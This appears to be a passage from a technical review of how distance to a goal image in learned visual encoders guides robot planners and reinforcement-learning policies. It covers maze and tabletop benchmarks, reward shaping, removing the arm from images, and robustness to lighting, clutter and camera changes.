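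The random walk describes the average over many runs better than it describes any single run. In Two-Room, You and colleagues found that the agent got trapped in one region in every failed episode. Their heatmaps showed false basins, which are areas far from the goal where the encoder distance to the goal was much lower than in the surrounding area. An agent circling in such a basin moves towards the goal about as often as away from it, so its average drift is also close to zero.

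The goal distance can form a plateau even if it varies a great deal between states, as long as the lower value is no more likely to belong to the state nearer the goal. In one of You and colleagues' examples, the distance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true path length for positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map. CEM still selects the candidates with the lowest distances, whether or not the differences reflect progress toward the goal.

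*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reports the same levelling-off in another copy of LeWM trained on Two-Room. The average embedding distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.0 at 60–80 units and 20.7 at 100–120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore improve the score. In 26 of the 37 failures on goals 100 steps away, the agent ended further from the goal than it started.

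Plan length matters even with an accurate measure of closeness. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this on Meta-World's tabletop tasks, using exact dynamics and the true distances of the hand and objects from their targets. With plans of five control steps, success fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five to twenty steps ahead. A useful first move can increase even the true distance, so part of the problem comes from rewarding closeness instead of progress, whichever encoder is used.

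### How much of the error comes from the wall

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that DotWall lacks, between 50 Two-Room goals in the agent's own room and 50 across the wall, all within the same range of straight-line distances. With LeWM's raw distance, the agent reached 10% of the same-room goals and 4% of those across the wall. With PLDM, another world model trained on the maze, it reached 4% of the same-room goals and 61% of those across the wall. The score can therefore fail on distant goals even when no wall is in the way.

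Scores that ignore the wall work surprisingly well. Li and colleagues trained a linear readout to find the agent's position from LeWM's embedding, then scored plans by the straight-line distance between positions. This raised success from 1.7% to 94.2% on another set of distant goals. The same change raised success from 26% to 88% on Singh's goals 100 steps away. Sakib and colleagues tested DINO-WM in a larger maze with goals 400 steps away. It solved 95% of 20 episodes when it scored plans only by the agent's true position, compared with 70% when it used its image distance. A score that falls steadily towards the goal seems to be most of what a planner needs in these mazes, even if the score ignores walls.

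Accounting for the wall can still help. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two frames of the same recording. For positions the same straight-line distance apart, its estimate was 24% higher if the wall lay between them, whereas LeWM's squared distance was 4% lower. Planning with the step estimate solved 49 of the 50 goals, five more than planning with the position readout. But on LeWM's released weights, the step estimate had a success rate of only 34%, compared with 70% for the position readout. Singh attributes this to larger prediction errors, which took the imagined states outside the range where the network's estimates were reliable.

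The raw score causes failures even when the dynamics are exact. On 100 Two-Room goals 75 steps away, You and colleagues found that LeWM's distance solved 24 with learned predictions and 19 with the simulator. NGC, their route-length score, solved 94 with learned predictions and 100 with the simulator. The broken pushes that spoiled NGC's routes on Push-T cannot occur in a maze.

The embedding contains the dot's position, but the directions used to read it out contribute little to the distance. Li and colleagues found that these directions made up only 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance. Planning with them alone succeeded in 90.8% of episodes, compared with 1.7% for planning with the rest. The object's share in Liu and Ding's placement scenes was similarly small, at 2.8%, but here the rest can't come from an arm or background because only the dot changes in the Two-Room image. Apart from prediction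 errors, the rest of the distance must therefore also depend on the dot's position in some less direct way.

You et al. propose that the embeddings lie on a curved surface, somewhat like a crumpled map. Points that are close on the map stay close when it is crumpled, but folds can also bring distant points together. Straight-line distance cuts across the folds, while NGC adds up short distances along the surface. As evidence, they show that methods based on each embedding's nearest neighbours recover the layout of the two rooms, while a method that preserves all straight-line distances folds the rooms onto each other. When they kept NGC's recorded frames but replaced the route lengths between them with straight-line distances, success on goals 75 steps away fell from 95% to 41%.

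### Encoders with a longer range

Embedding distance does not always plateau when the encoder is trained on the maze. Singh compared four versions of LeWM on Two-Room. In two, the embedding distance kept rising over the whole range of true distances, and the planner reached 80% and 66% of goals 100 steps away. In the other two, including the released version, the distance levelled off and the planner reached 26% and 14%. This limits Sakib and colleagues' conclusion that a short range comes from comparing whole images. The cause of the difference is unclear because several training settings changed together and each version was trained only once. The version with the largest one-step prediction error planned best, so low prediction error did not predict success.

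LeWM versions also differ in how they represent the wall. Singh's *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an earlier version in which positions on opposite sides of the wall were 1.79 times as far apart in the embedding as equally distant positions in the same room. Singh measured this before correcting the training procedure. The 4% lower squared distance across the wall comes from the later version, in which this separation had disappeared.

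Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, trained for a better distance directly. They added a small trainable layer to frozen DINOv2 and penalised sharp turns in the path that a recording traces through the embedding space. If v and v′ are the changes in embedding over two consecutive steps, the penalty is

$$1 - \frac{v \cdot v'}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert v'\rVert} ,$$

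which is zero when the path continues in a straight line. With goals at most 25 steps away and replanning after every action, unmodified DINOv2 patches already gave 77% to 81% success in three mazes. The added layer with the penalty gave 99% to 100%. On PointMaze-Medium goals 50 steps away, the figures were 65% and 88%. Part of the gain came from the layer itself, which raised the 65% to 72% without the penalty. Wang and colleagues also trained the world model together with the layer, so better predictions may account for some of the improvement.

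## Training policies on the distance alone

A planner compares short futures from one starting state, acts, and then compares again. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, a network that chooses every action, over many thousands of practice steps. The policy also determines which states the robot visits. If the robot reaches a state with a misleadingly low goal distance, training makes it return there more often, so a rare error in the score can become the robot's usual behaviour.

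A failed training run is weak evidence that the distance rewarded the wrong outcome, because reinforcement learning also fails when the robot has too little practice or never happens to make the right movement. A robot that collects a high reward in a wrong state would be stronger evidence.

### Reward for standing still

Suppose the goal distance starts at 1 and the reward at each step is the negative of the distance. One policy moves the arm straight to its final pose without touching the object. Its distance stays at 1 for 10 steps, then drops to 0.2 and remains there. Another policy completes the task, but its distance stays at 1 for 50 steps before dropping to 0. In a 100-step episode, the first policy collects a total reward of −28 and the second −50. The second collects more only in episodes longer than 210 steps, even though the completed task has the lowest distance of any state.

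Ma and colleagues instead reward the decrease in distance. Without discounting, this ranks the two policies correctly, since waiting gets 0.8 and completing the task gets 1. With a discount factor of 0.98, the ranking is wrong again. Waiting gets about 0.65 and completing the task gets about 0.36, because the reward for completing the task comes 40 steps later.

Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, point out that this reward differs slightly from potential-based shaping, a kind of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best. If Φ(s) is the closeness of state s to the goal, such as the negative of the distance, and s′ is the next state, then

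$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s') .$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. Its discounted sum telescopes, and in an endless episode the sum is the same for every policy. Shaping can therefore speed up learning from a success reward, but it cannot define a task by itself. The last term depends on where the robot is, and the robot receives it at every step it stays there. At γ = 0.98 the term is only 2% of Φ(s′), but over a long wait its discounted sum approaches Φ(s′).

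Biza and colleagues also compared rewarding closeness with rewarding the increase in closeness, using a reward model that they kept training as the robot learned. Both rewards worked about equally well for picking up a cube, but rewarding the increase worked much better on two harder tasks, moving a can and stacking cubes.

### Adding a success signal

Noh found that VIP's reward alone did not speed up learning on Meta-World, where the robot had very little practice, but that combining it with a completion reward and demonstrations did. With the combination, the robot first learned to copy a handful of demonstrations, and training then replayed them disproportionately often compared with the robot's own attempts.

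This recipe differs from using VIP's reward alone in three ways, so the gain could come largely from the demonstrations. The demonstrations may also have made the distance more useful, since a policy that starts near a demonstrated route mostly visits states where the distance is fairly reliable. Noh's result is about how fast the robot learned, not where it ended up. VIP's reward alone may have been ineffective because it was flat, because it was wrong, or because the robot had too little practice.

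Frozen features can support a useful reward on Meta-World if a network learns how to weight them. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on frozen DINOv3 patches to rank states in the same order as the simulator's hand-made rewards. They used its output for potential-based shaping on top of a success reward. The policies received object positions directly from the simulator, so the images affected only the reward. Robots learned a few of the eight tasks, such as closing a window, from the success reward alone, but needed shaping for most of the others. They did not test plain goal distance, so their result shows what the features contain but not how badly the distance would have done.

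### A cube left on the table

Biza and colleagues show an example in which a model trained the same way as VIP gave a high value to an image where the arm matched its pose in the goal image but had not picked up the cube. They write that learning robots tend to find such states because they are easier to reach than the real goal. The example is a single pair of images, so it doesn't show how often failed runs ended this way.

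Their training experiments used a simulated Franka arm on four tasks: Lift and Pick cube, which both involve picking up a cube, and the can and stacking tasks. In each case the robot received both a success reward and a learned reward. For one baseline, they fine-tuned a VIP-type model on videos of the task, then froze it while the robot learned. The model's reward used the angle between embeddings instead of the straight-line distance.

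With this frozen reward, the robot learned only Lift. The success reward alone generally did no better, so the frozen reward did not lead to success on any additional task. This is evidence that the frozen reward was unhelpful, but not that it led the robot to a wrong state.

Lift and Pick cube differ mainly in their camera angle and appearance, and the cube looks smaller in Pick cube. Biza and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards in Pick cube depended on the arm and not on the cube. That would fit Liu and Ding's finding that an object's patches account for only a small share of the distance. But a small cube is also harder for the policy to see, and the success reward alone failed on Pick cube too.

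The repair, called Goal-Contrastive Rewards (GCR), gives better evidence about the cause. It collects frames from the ends of recent failed runs and trains the encoder to move them away from the goal. With S for the similarity of two embeddings, g and g′ for two images of successful endings, and g₋ for an image from the end of a failed run, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP}} + \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\omega_1 S(g, g') + \omega_2 S(g, g_-)\bigr] ,$$

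where ω₁ and ω₂ set the strength of the two new terms. The first makes successful endings more similar to one another, and the second makes failed endings less similar to successful ones.

With GCR, the robot learned Lift, Pick cube and the can task in all four training runs and stacking in one of four. When VIP's training was continued on the robot's own runs instead, the robot still learned only Lift, probably because VIP treats even a failed run's last frame as a goal, so its training does little to separate that frame from the real goal image. The comparison suggests that failed endings were scoring too well. However, GCR also added the term for successful endings, so separating failed endings may not account for the whole gain.

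Demonstrations did not make up for a poor reward on the can task. When Biza and colleagues added 100 demonstrations to the training data but gave only a success reward, the robot never completed the task. When they added GCR's reward to the success reward, 20 demonstrations were enough for the robot to complete it.

They also tested GCR on real robots. Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, learned to open a drawer, and a Franka arm learned to lift a plush toy and to open a kettle by pressing its button. Each task took one to two hours to learn, and training with the success reward alone did not work. These tests had no frozen-reward baseline, so they don't show that a real robot would exploit a frozen reward.

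Plotting reward against true success during training can show such exploitation directly. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the two for Robo-Dopamine, a trained progress estimator that does not use goal distance, on a simulated task of closing a microwave. The 20% of training checkpoints with the highest reward had an average success rate of only 0.5%.

Their own reward reached 100% on the same measure using frozen features. It predicts how the features should change over half a second of a successful run, then compares that prediction with the actual change. Like the near targets in Graph Anchors, this avoids measuring the distance to a goal that is still far away. The same plot for a frozen goal distance would show whether that distance misleads the policy or only fails to guide it.

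### Taking the arm out of the image

Leaving the robot out of the score helped Hu and colleagues' planner push objects. In *Ag2Manip*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar fix in reinforcement learning, on 24 tasks from three simulators, including FrankaKitchen. Each task had nine training runs, one for each combination of three cameras and three random seeds. The policies read positions from the simulator, so the encoder affected only the reward.

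For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues retrained R3M and VIP with the same kitchen videos and network design as their own encoder. Before training their own encoder, they cut the people out of the videos and filled in the gaps. They also removed the robot from the images this encoder scored. Its training objective was otherwise close to R3M's.

The table separates six tasks in which the robot pushes something shut, such as a drawer or a microwave door, from the other 18.

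| Reward | All tasks (%) | Pushing something shut (of 54 runs) | Other tasks (of 162 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 11.1 | 23 | 1 |
| VIP | 12.0 | 23 | 3 |
| Ag2Manip, robot's own actions | 43.5 | 53 | 41 |
| Ag2Manip, simplified actions | 78.7 | 52 | 118 |

R3M and VIP succeeded almost only at pushing things shut. As in Sakib and colleagues' drawer-closing task, moving the hand to its final pose may be enough to complete these tasks. But a third baseline, Eureka, also succeeded mostly on them, and it uses reward code written by a language model instead of image distance, so these tasks may simply be the easiest to complete by accident.

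Removing people and robots raised success from 11.1% to 43.5%, even with the robot's ordinary actions. This is the strongest evidence from reinforcement learning that the arm's appearance harms the reward. It doesn't isolate the arm's share of the distance, because retraining the encoder without people also removed the difference between human hands in the videos and a robot gripper in the simulator.

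Li and colleagues also changed the shape of the reward. With p for the fraction of the starting distance that the robot has removed, it is

$$r = \begin{cases} e^{4p} - 1 & \text{if } p > 0 \\ e^{p} - 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The printed formula has the opposite sign when similarity is a negative distance, but this version matches the paper's description. A state halfway to the goal gives a reward of 6.4 per step, while a state 1.5 times as far from the goal as the start gives a penalty of only 0.4. Detours are therefore penalized only slightly, but a wrong state that looks close to the goal gives a high reward every step the robot stays there. Replacing this formula with plain similarity lowered the full system's success rate from 78.7% to 67.6%. If R3M and VIP used plain similarity, that may explain part of their deficit.

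Without an arm in the image, the reward is also nearly flat until the object moves. The version with the robot's own actions never opened the full-size door, pulled open the drawer or picked up the cube. Ag2Manip's simplified actions deal with this by replacing the robot with a small free-floating sphere during training. A separate program finds places where a gripper could take hold. When the sphere comes near one, it attaches to the object, and the policy learns which forces to apply. A conversion step then turns the result into movements of the real arm. This raised success to 78.7%, which means that much of the full system's gain came from making objects easier to reach and hold.

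Every method failed to press the button in all nine of its runs. Li and colleagues attribute their own method's failure to the small change in the button's appearance, which would make the reward almost flat. They report low success for R3M and VIP but do not show that the policies settled in a wrong pose. A ranking test on expert runs compared frame order with closeness to the goal. The average rank correlation was 0.474 for R3M, 0.401 for VIP and 0.740 for Ag2Manip, but expert runs do not include failures.

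*Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023) describes a compromise that keeps the hand's position but not its appearance. The method removes the hand or gripper from the scene and marks its highest point with a green dot in a separate image. A progress estimator can then use the hand's approach to the object without having to equate a human hand with a gripper.

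*Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (2022) tests removal on a real mobile robot. Its method, WHIRL, uses a program to remove the person from a video of someone doing the task and the robot from a video of its attempt. It then scores the attempt by the distance between the embeddings of the two whole videos. The robot starts from movements extracted from the human video, then practises variations and keeps the ones with the best scores.

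Before practice, the robot succeeded in about 43% of drawer trials and 40% of door trials. Practice raised these rates to 83% and 92% when the human and the robot were removed from the videos, but only to 47% and 53% when they were left in, so the reward in that case did little to help the robot improve. These success rates don't show what the failed attempts looked like. The human and the robot also look very different, which can spoil a comparison of their videos even if neither affects the distance more than the object does.

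Jonnavittula, Parekh and Losey (2024), in *VIEW*, observed wrong states when they rebuilt WHIRL from its published description. The program they used to remove the robot from images left parts of it in several frames, even after they fine-tuned the program on 400 images of their own robot. The robot then received high exploration rewards without moving the object, and often settled on positions far from it. This reward measures change between frames, not closeness to a goal, so the result is only indirect evidence about goal distance, but it shows how the movement of an arm left in the image can produce reward.

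Their rebuilt version also had a problem with the reward for completing the task, which does measure distance to the human video. This reward was almost the same whether the robot only grasped the object or went on to finish, and the robot often got stuck after learning to grasp. The reward had plateaued, rather than being higher for the wrong state. Jonnavittula and colleagues replaced both rewards with ones based on the object's tracked position. The new rewards stayed low until the object moved and rose more clearly between the grasp and the finished task.

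## Changes of lighting, background, clutter and camera with the objects unmoved

In almost all the experiments so far, the goal image and the robot's camera images showed the same room, from the same camera and in the same light. A user may photograph the tidy kitchen in the evening and run the robot the next morning, when the sun is on the counter and someone has left a mug by the sink. Such changes usually raise the goal distance of every state. They cause a wrong outcome only if an unfinished state ends up with a smaller goal distance than the finished one.

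### A test with the objects held still

The cleanest test leaves the arm and every object where they are, changes only the picture, and measures how far the embedding moves. It then divides this shift by the shift that real progress causes. Let φ(s, v) be the embedding of physical state s seen under conditions v, meaning the light, background, clutter and camera. With v for the conditions in the goal image, v′ for the new ones and g for the finished state, the ratio is

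$$Q = \frac{\lVert \varphi(s, v') - \varphi(s, v) \rVert}{\lVert \varphi(s, v) - \varphi(g, v) \rVert} .$$

If the new conditions shift the embeddings of both the finished and the unfinished state by less than half the distance between them, the finished state stays closer to the goal image, because it lies less than half that distance from the goal image and the unfinished state lies more than half. With larger shifts, which state is closer also depends on the direction of the shift.

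Suppose the new light moves every embedding by the same vector b. With $x_s = \varphi(s, v) - \varphi(g, v)$, the squared goal distance becomes

$$\lVert x_s + b \rVert^2 = \lVert x_s \rVert^2 + 2\, b \cdot x_s + \lVert b \rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every state, so it cannot change their order, but the middle term can. The middle term leaves the order unchanged if b is at right angles to all the differences between candidates. New wallpaper would come close to this if it changed only patches that show bare wall in every candidate, and Q could then be 10 without affecting the ranking.

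A shift along the direction of progress is much worse. For example, if the finished state is at 0 on a line, a half-finished state at 1 and an untouched object at 2, a lighting change that moves every state by −2 gives the untouched object a perfect score of 0 and the finished task the worst score, 2. This happens even though Q for the untouched object is only 1.

Adding the same constant to every squared distance wouldn't change which plan CEM picks, but it can weaken the signal for a robot learning by trial and error if the reward uses the ordinary distance, as VIP's does. If the squared distance falls from 1 to 0 as the robot finishes, the robot earns a reward of 1. If a new background adds 100 to both squared distances, the ordinary distance falls from √101 to √100 and the reward is about 0.05, which is 20 times smaller.

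Taking a new goal photograph under the new conditions removes b entirely, because b then appears in both embeddings. Another remedy is to compare changes instead of images. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) describes tasks specified by before and after pictures of a matching object outside the robot's scene. One version of its score compares the change between those pictures with the change in the robot's scene since the start. Subtracting the start image cancels any shift that is the same for all states, but not one that depends on the arm's position, such as a shift caused by the arm's shadow.

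### How far the features move

Qi and Yang (*RoboMP-DINOv2*, 2026) made paired images of the same simulator state, one clean and one with added clutter or recoloured objects. They measured the shift in a DINOv2-based encoder's features as a percentage of the clean feature vector's length. Across five tasks, with 1,269 to 4,740 pairs each, the average shift ranged from 0.15% to 22.9% for clutter and from 1.7% to 16.8% for recolouring.

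These figures give only the numerator of Q. If finishing the task moves the features by 50% of their length, a shift of 22.9% gives a safe ratio of 0.46. If it moves them by 10%, the ratio is 2.3. Even a shift of 0.15% could matter if all the images from a task have nearly the same features, because progress would then move them very little too. Qi and Yang also fine-tuned the encoder jointly with a robot policy, so it was not frozen, and the original DINOv2's features might shift more or less.

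In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) used frozen DINOv2 to embed images of three PointMaze states, each rendered against three backgrounds. They plotted the embeddings along the two directions of greatest variation. Images of the same state with different backgrounds lay far apart along the first direction, so the background dominated the variation.

This suggests a large Q, perhaps above 1, which is plausible because changing the background affects most patches, while moving a small ball affects few. But if the ball's position shows up mainly in directions other than that of the background shift, the shift would add nearly the same amount to every state's distance from the goal. Three states are too few to tell whether this happens, and the plot gives no distances to a goal image.

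### Background

Toso and colleagues also tested planning with DINO-WM, the world model built on frozen DINOv2, using 50 start-goal pairs per condition. They report relative drops, which correspond to the success rates below. The second column gives results for models trained with altered backgrounds in 40% of the recordings. The Push-T model was trained on only 1,000 samples.

| Test condition | PointMaze (%) | PointMaze, trained on varied backgrounds (%) | Push-T, little training data (%) |
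|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | 82 | 48 |
| Slight colour change | 72 | 82 | 38 |
| Colour gradient | 60 | 82 | 38 |
| Large colour change | 56 | 68 | 14 |
| Large colour gradient | 48 | 64 | 24 |
| Moving coloured dots | 78 | 82 | 12 |

The second column suggests that the world model caused failures that, from the first column alone, could be blamed on the distance. DINOv2 stayed frozen in both, so training on varied backgrounds changed the predictions but not how they were scored. After that training, success under the slight change and the gradient matched success on the original background. The distance was evidently good enough for those two conditions, and the earlier drops in success came mostly from a predictor that had never seen such backgrounds. The large gradient went beyond the variations used in training, so the remaining drop there could come from either the predictor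 or the distance.

Toso and colleagues' remedy is a small encoder, trained on top of DINOv2, that places two states close together if they are predicted to develop similarly. With it, PointMaze success stayed between 76% and 86% in all the conditions. But the encoder changed both the score and the space in which the predictor worked, so the gain does not show which of the two had caused the problem.

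In a second set of background tests, reported in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), DINO-WM solved 92% of Push-T tasks whose starts and goals came from expert recordings. It solved 20% when they came from recordings of random movements, and 10% when the canvas colour was also changed. The new colour therefore accounts for at most 10 of the 82 points between 92% and 10%. DINO-WM's percentages are all multiples of two, which suggests 50 runs each. The canvas effect would then be 10 successes against 5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

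An earlier version of the platform, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), reports 94% success on expert recordings, 12% on random ones and 10% to 20% when different colours were changed. Compared with the 12% result, changing the colours had no clear effect, but success was already so low that neither test could have shown more than a small drop.

Encoders trained on the task itself started with higher success rates and lost more when the canvas changed colour. On the random recordings, success fell from 50.8% to 6% for both LeWM and PLDM. LeWM did well on backgrounds near the original white and on green ones, which match the target marker painted on the canvas, but its success collapsed on strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suspect that it relies on particular contrasts between foreground and background.

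They also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed runs, using 256 runs in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings. The two distributions overlapped heavily for both LeWM and PLDM. The score could therefore be at fault, but average error is a poor measure of whether a predictor ranks actions correctly, because a small error in the few numbers that encode the block's position can matter more than a large error elsewhere.

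Neither group compared a goal image taken before the change with one taken after it. Maes and colleagues take the start and goal from the same recording, so when the canvas is blue, the goal image shows a blue canvas too. Much of the visual shift would then cancel out of the distance, making the predictor the more likely cause of failure. A test of an outdated goal image would have to keep the old image, change the background and use exact dynamics in place of the predictor.

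### Clutter

An object that is in the scene but not in the goal image adds to the distance wherever it stands. If it stays fully visible and untouched, it adds roughly the same amount to every candidate. But the robot can reduce this amount without doing the task, either by holding its arm in front of the object or by pushing it out of the picture. Suppose every patch contributes equally, a stray mug changes 12 patches, and moving the target object to its goal would correct only 8. Clearing away the mug would then reduce the distance more than doing the task.

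No published experiment seems to test for this behaviour under a frozen goal distance. The planning tests with clutter measure only success, and their results differ widely. In Toso and colleagues' maze, DINO-WM lost one success in 50 when moving dots that could not touch the ball were added. In Push-T, it lost three quarters of its successes when dots were added. The Push-T model's small training set may explain part of the difference, since it covered far less of the normal scene and the model already performed poorly without the dots.

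Maes and colleagues added stationary squares to the Push-T image and found that planners tolerated a few but got rapidly worse as the number grew. This pattern is equally consistent with a growing visual shift and with a failing predictor.

*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) reports a 20% success rate for DINO-WM in scenes with new objects. It attributes the failures to the world model, which predicted familiar objects wrongly when unfamiliar ones were present. The paper's method alters the camera image before prediction to reduce the new objects' influence, and this raised both prediction accuracy and the success rate. This supports the proposed cause, but altering the image can also bring it closer to the goal image, so the distance score may have improved too.

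### Lighting

Lighting is the most ordinary of these changes but has the least evidence. No one seems to have tested it directly by taking the goal image under one light, running the robot under another, and measuring the reward or planning success.

The closest test is in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), which tested predictions on altered input images. In one condition, it multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and added a small random offset. In another, it added random noise to the pixels. It then scored images reconstructed from the model's embeddings using SSIM, a measure of how alike two images are. With noise, DINO-WM's score on a lifting task fell by 4.8%. This drop is weak evidence about the reward, because the ranking of candidates can change even when a reconstruction looks almost right.

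Scaling the colours also imitates a change of light only mildly, because it changes the whole image in the same way. Moving a lamp to the other side of the table moves shadows and highlights. The arm's shadow moves with the arm, so the resulting shift differs between candidates. DINOv2's training on altered photographs probably helps against a uniform change of brightness, but nobody has measured how much a moving shadow still affects the goal distance.

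### Camera position

Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2-AC worked well only from some camera positions. They tried several by hand and used the best one for all their robot experiments. They attribute this sensitivity to how the predictor interprets commands. A command such as "5 cm along the x axis" is relative to the robot's base, but the model receives no information about where the camera is. It has to infer the direction of the axis from the image, and the base is often out of view.

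They measured the resulting error as follows:

1. Place the camera at one of several angles around the table, between roughly 35 and 85 degrees from the robot's base.
2. Let the arm make 200 random moves in the horizontal plane and record an image after each.
3. For each pair of consecutive images, use the second as the goal image and find the command whose predicted result has the lowest goal distance.
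4. Fit the linear map that best turns these inferred commands into the real ones.

The map was close to a rotation with a change of scale, and the angle of rotation grew almost in proportion to the camera's position. For a given camera position, the inferred movements were roughly right but turned by a fixed angle. Even after fitting, the inferred commands were off by about 1.6 cm on average, for real moves of about 5 cm.

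The second image in each pair is the real result of the real command, so a predictor with exact dynamics would reproduce the goal image from that command, giving a distance of zero from any camera position. The predictor must therefore have caused the wrong choice, which largely rules out the goal distance as the cause. Assran and colleagues point out that a robot could correct the error by first making some random moves and then rotating all later commands, though they did not do so in their experiments.

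Replanning reduces the harm from the rotation. If an arm 20 cm from its goal moves 5 cm in a direction 30 degrees off course, it ends up 15.9 cm away instead of 15. In the reaching tests, the arm always came within 4 cm of its goal, though by a less direct route. Closing a gripper on the rim of a cup leaves less room for such errors.

Moving the camera after the user has taken the goal photograph does affect the distance. Suppose each patch covers 4 cm of the table and someone knocks the camera so that everything appears one patch further left. If the robot places the object 4 cm too far to the right, the object fills the same patch as in the goal image. If the rest of the mismatch, including the table's shift in the image, is the same for all candidates, this position has the lowest distance. A 4 cm error would fail Meta-World's button and drawer tasks.

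Direct tests of such a mismatch also seem to be missing. Ma and colleagues' simulated kitchen had three cameras, each with its own goal image, so those results include no comparisons between views.

### Policies that use frozen features

Many more experiments have tested policies under these changes. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, trained policies to copy demonstrations on ten Meta-World tasks, using 14 frozen encoders. They argue that small changes disrupt the policies because the policies overfit to fixed parts of the scene, such as the table's texture. Keeping the encoder frozen and training an attention layer to pick out the relevant patches made the policies more robust in altered scenes. The features therefore still contained usable information after the change, just as the features in the tabletop tests still contained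 information about the object's position.

In Qi and Yang's experiments, clutter lowered the average success of a DINOv2 policy from 50.7% to 41.0%. Recolouring the objects lowered success more. Even a version trained with random colours over the whole image succeeded only 19.1% of the time with unseen object colours, although some of those tests also moved the objects. Both policies had fine-tuned encoders.

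Pretrained features can also help. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) trained agents with DINOv2, CLIP or an encoder learned from scratch, then tested them on a new table texture and on a simulated motorway in fog and darkness. The agents with pretrained encoders did much better under these severe changes. An earlier comparison that the paper cites, which used frozen encoders and milder changes, had found the opposite. In the 2025 study, updating only the last quarter of the encoder's layers gave the best average performance under the most extreme changes.

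All these results are indirect evidence about goal distance, because a policy can fail where the reward would not. The policy turns features into an action, so a constant shift b gives it inputs unlike any in its training, and its small errors add up over a run. A planner using exact dynamics only compares candidates with one another, and most of the shift may cancel in that comparison.

Conversely, moving a lamp might leave a policy unaffected but change which state has the lowest goal distance. A policy trained under many lights can learn to ignore the encoder outputs that vary with lighting, whereas a frozen distance still includes them all. A policy that needs no goal image also doesn't have to match a photograph taken under the old lighting.

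## Tasks in which the distance leads to the right outcome

Robots have also completed real tasks guided only by distance to a goal image in a frozen encoder. A success is usually better evidence about the distance than a failure, because success requires the score, the predictor and the search to all work well enough. The exceptions are tasks that an arm can complete by accident, such as pushing a drawer shut.

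### Real arms in two new labs

Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two labs that did not appear in its training recordings. Both arms used the same network weights, and each had a single colour camera. Planning each move took 16 seconds, with 800 candidates sampled in each of ten rounds of CEM. The planner planned only one move ahead, and a move could take the hand at most about 13 cm.

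The table gives success rates in percent, with ten trials per task in each lab. The comparison is Octo, a network trained to copy recorded robot actions, which also received goal images.

| Task | Goal images | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 1 | 70 | 60 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
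| Carry a cup | 1 | 90 | 60 | 15 |
| Carry a box | 1 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 3 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 3 | 80 | 50 | 10 |

Picking up and placing an object required two intermediate goal images as well as an image of the finished task. The first showed the object in the gripper, and the second showed it near its destination. The planner aimed at the three images in turn, for four, ten and four moves. Assran and colleagues say that doing this task without intermediate images would need longer plans, which they leave to future work. Reaching for a cup can temporarily increase the distance to the goal image, and a planner that looks only one move ahead would rarely accept that increase.

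The robots succeeded in 65% of the trials that asked them to place the box but in only 25% of those that asked them just to grasp it, even though placing includes a grasp. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap with 20 trials of each task, so the grasping trials were probably harder. Assran and colleagues attribute the failures to imprecise actions. To hold the cup, the robot had to put one finger inside the rim, and to hold the box, it had to open the gripper wide enough. The gripper's width changes only a small part of the image, so it may have little effect on the distance, but we can't distinguish this effect from prediction errors in these trials.

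For one reaching move, Assran and colleagues plotted the encoder distance between the goal image and the predicted result of many possible moves. The distance fell smoothly to a minimum at a move in the right direction, but that move was about 5 cm long and the true move was 10 cm. The planner can make up the difference when it chooses its next move.

The same kind of search did much worse with Cosmos, a video generator that Assran and colleagues adapted to robot commands. It succeeded in 80% of reaching trials and never placed an object. However, the search tried only a tenth as many candidates, and still took four minutes per move, so its smaller size may explain part of the difference.

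### Patches against single vectors

Planning on frozen DINOv2 patches began with DINO-WM, which Zhou and colleagues tested on six simulated tasks. They also tried encoders that represent each image as a single vector, training a new world model for each encoder. The first four results below are success rates over 50 start-goal pairs. The last two, taken over ten runs, are Chamfer distances between the final shape and the goal shape, so lower is better.

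| Encoder | Maze (%) | Two rooms (%) | Arm reaching (%) | Push-T (%) | Rope | Loose particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| ResNet | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| DINO, one vector | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| DINOv2 patches | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

In the last two tasks, a robot arm moves a rope or gathers scattered particles into a square. The rope or particles probably cover more of the image than a single small object, so they would account for more of the distance.

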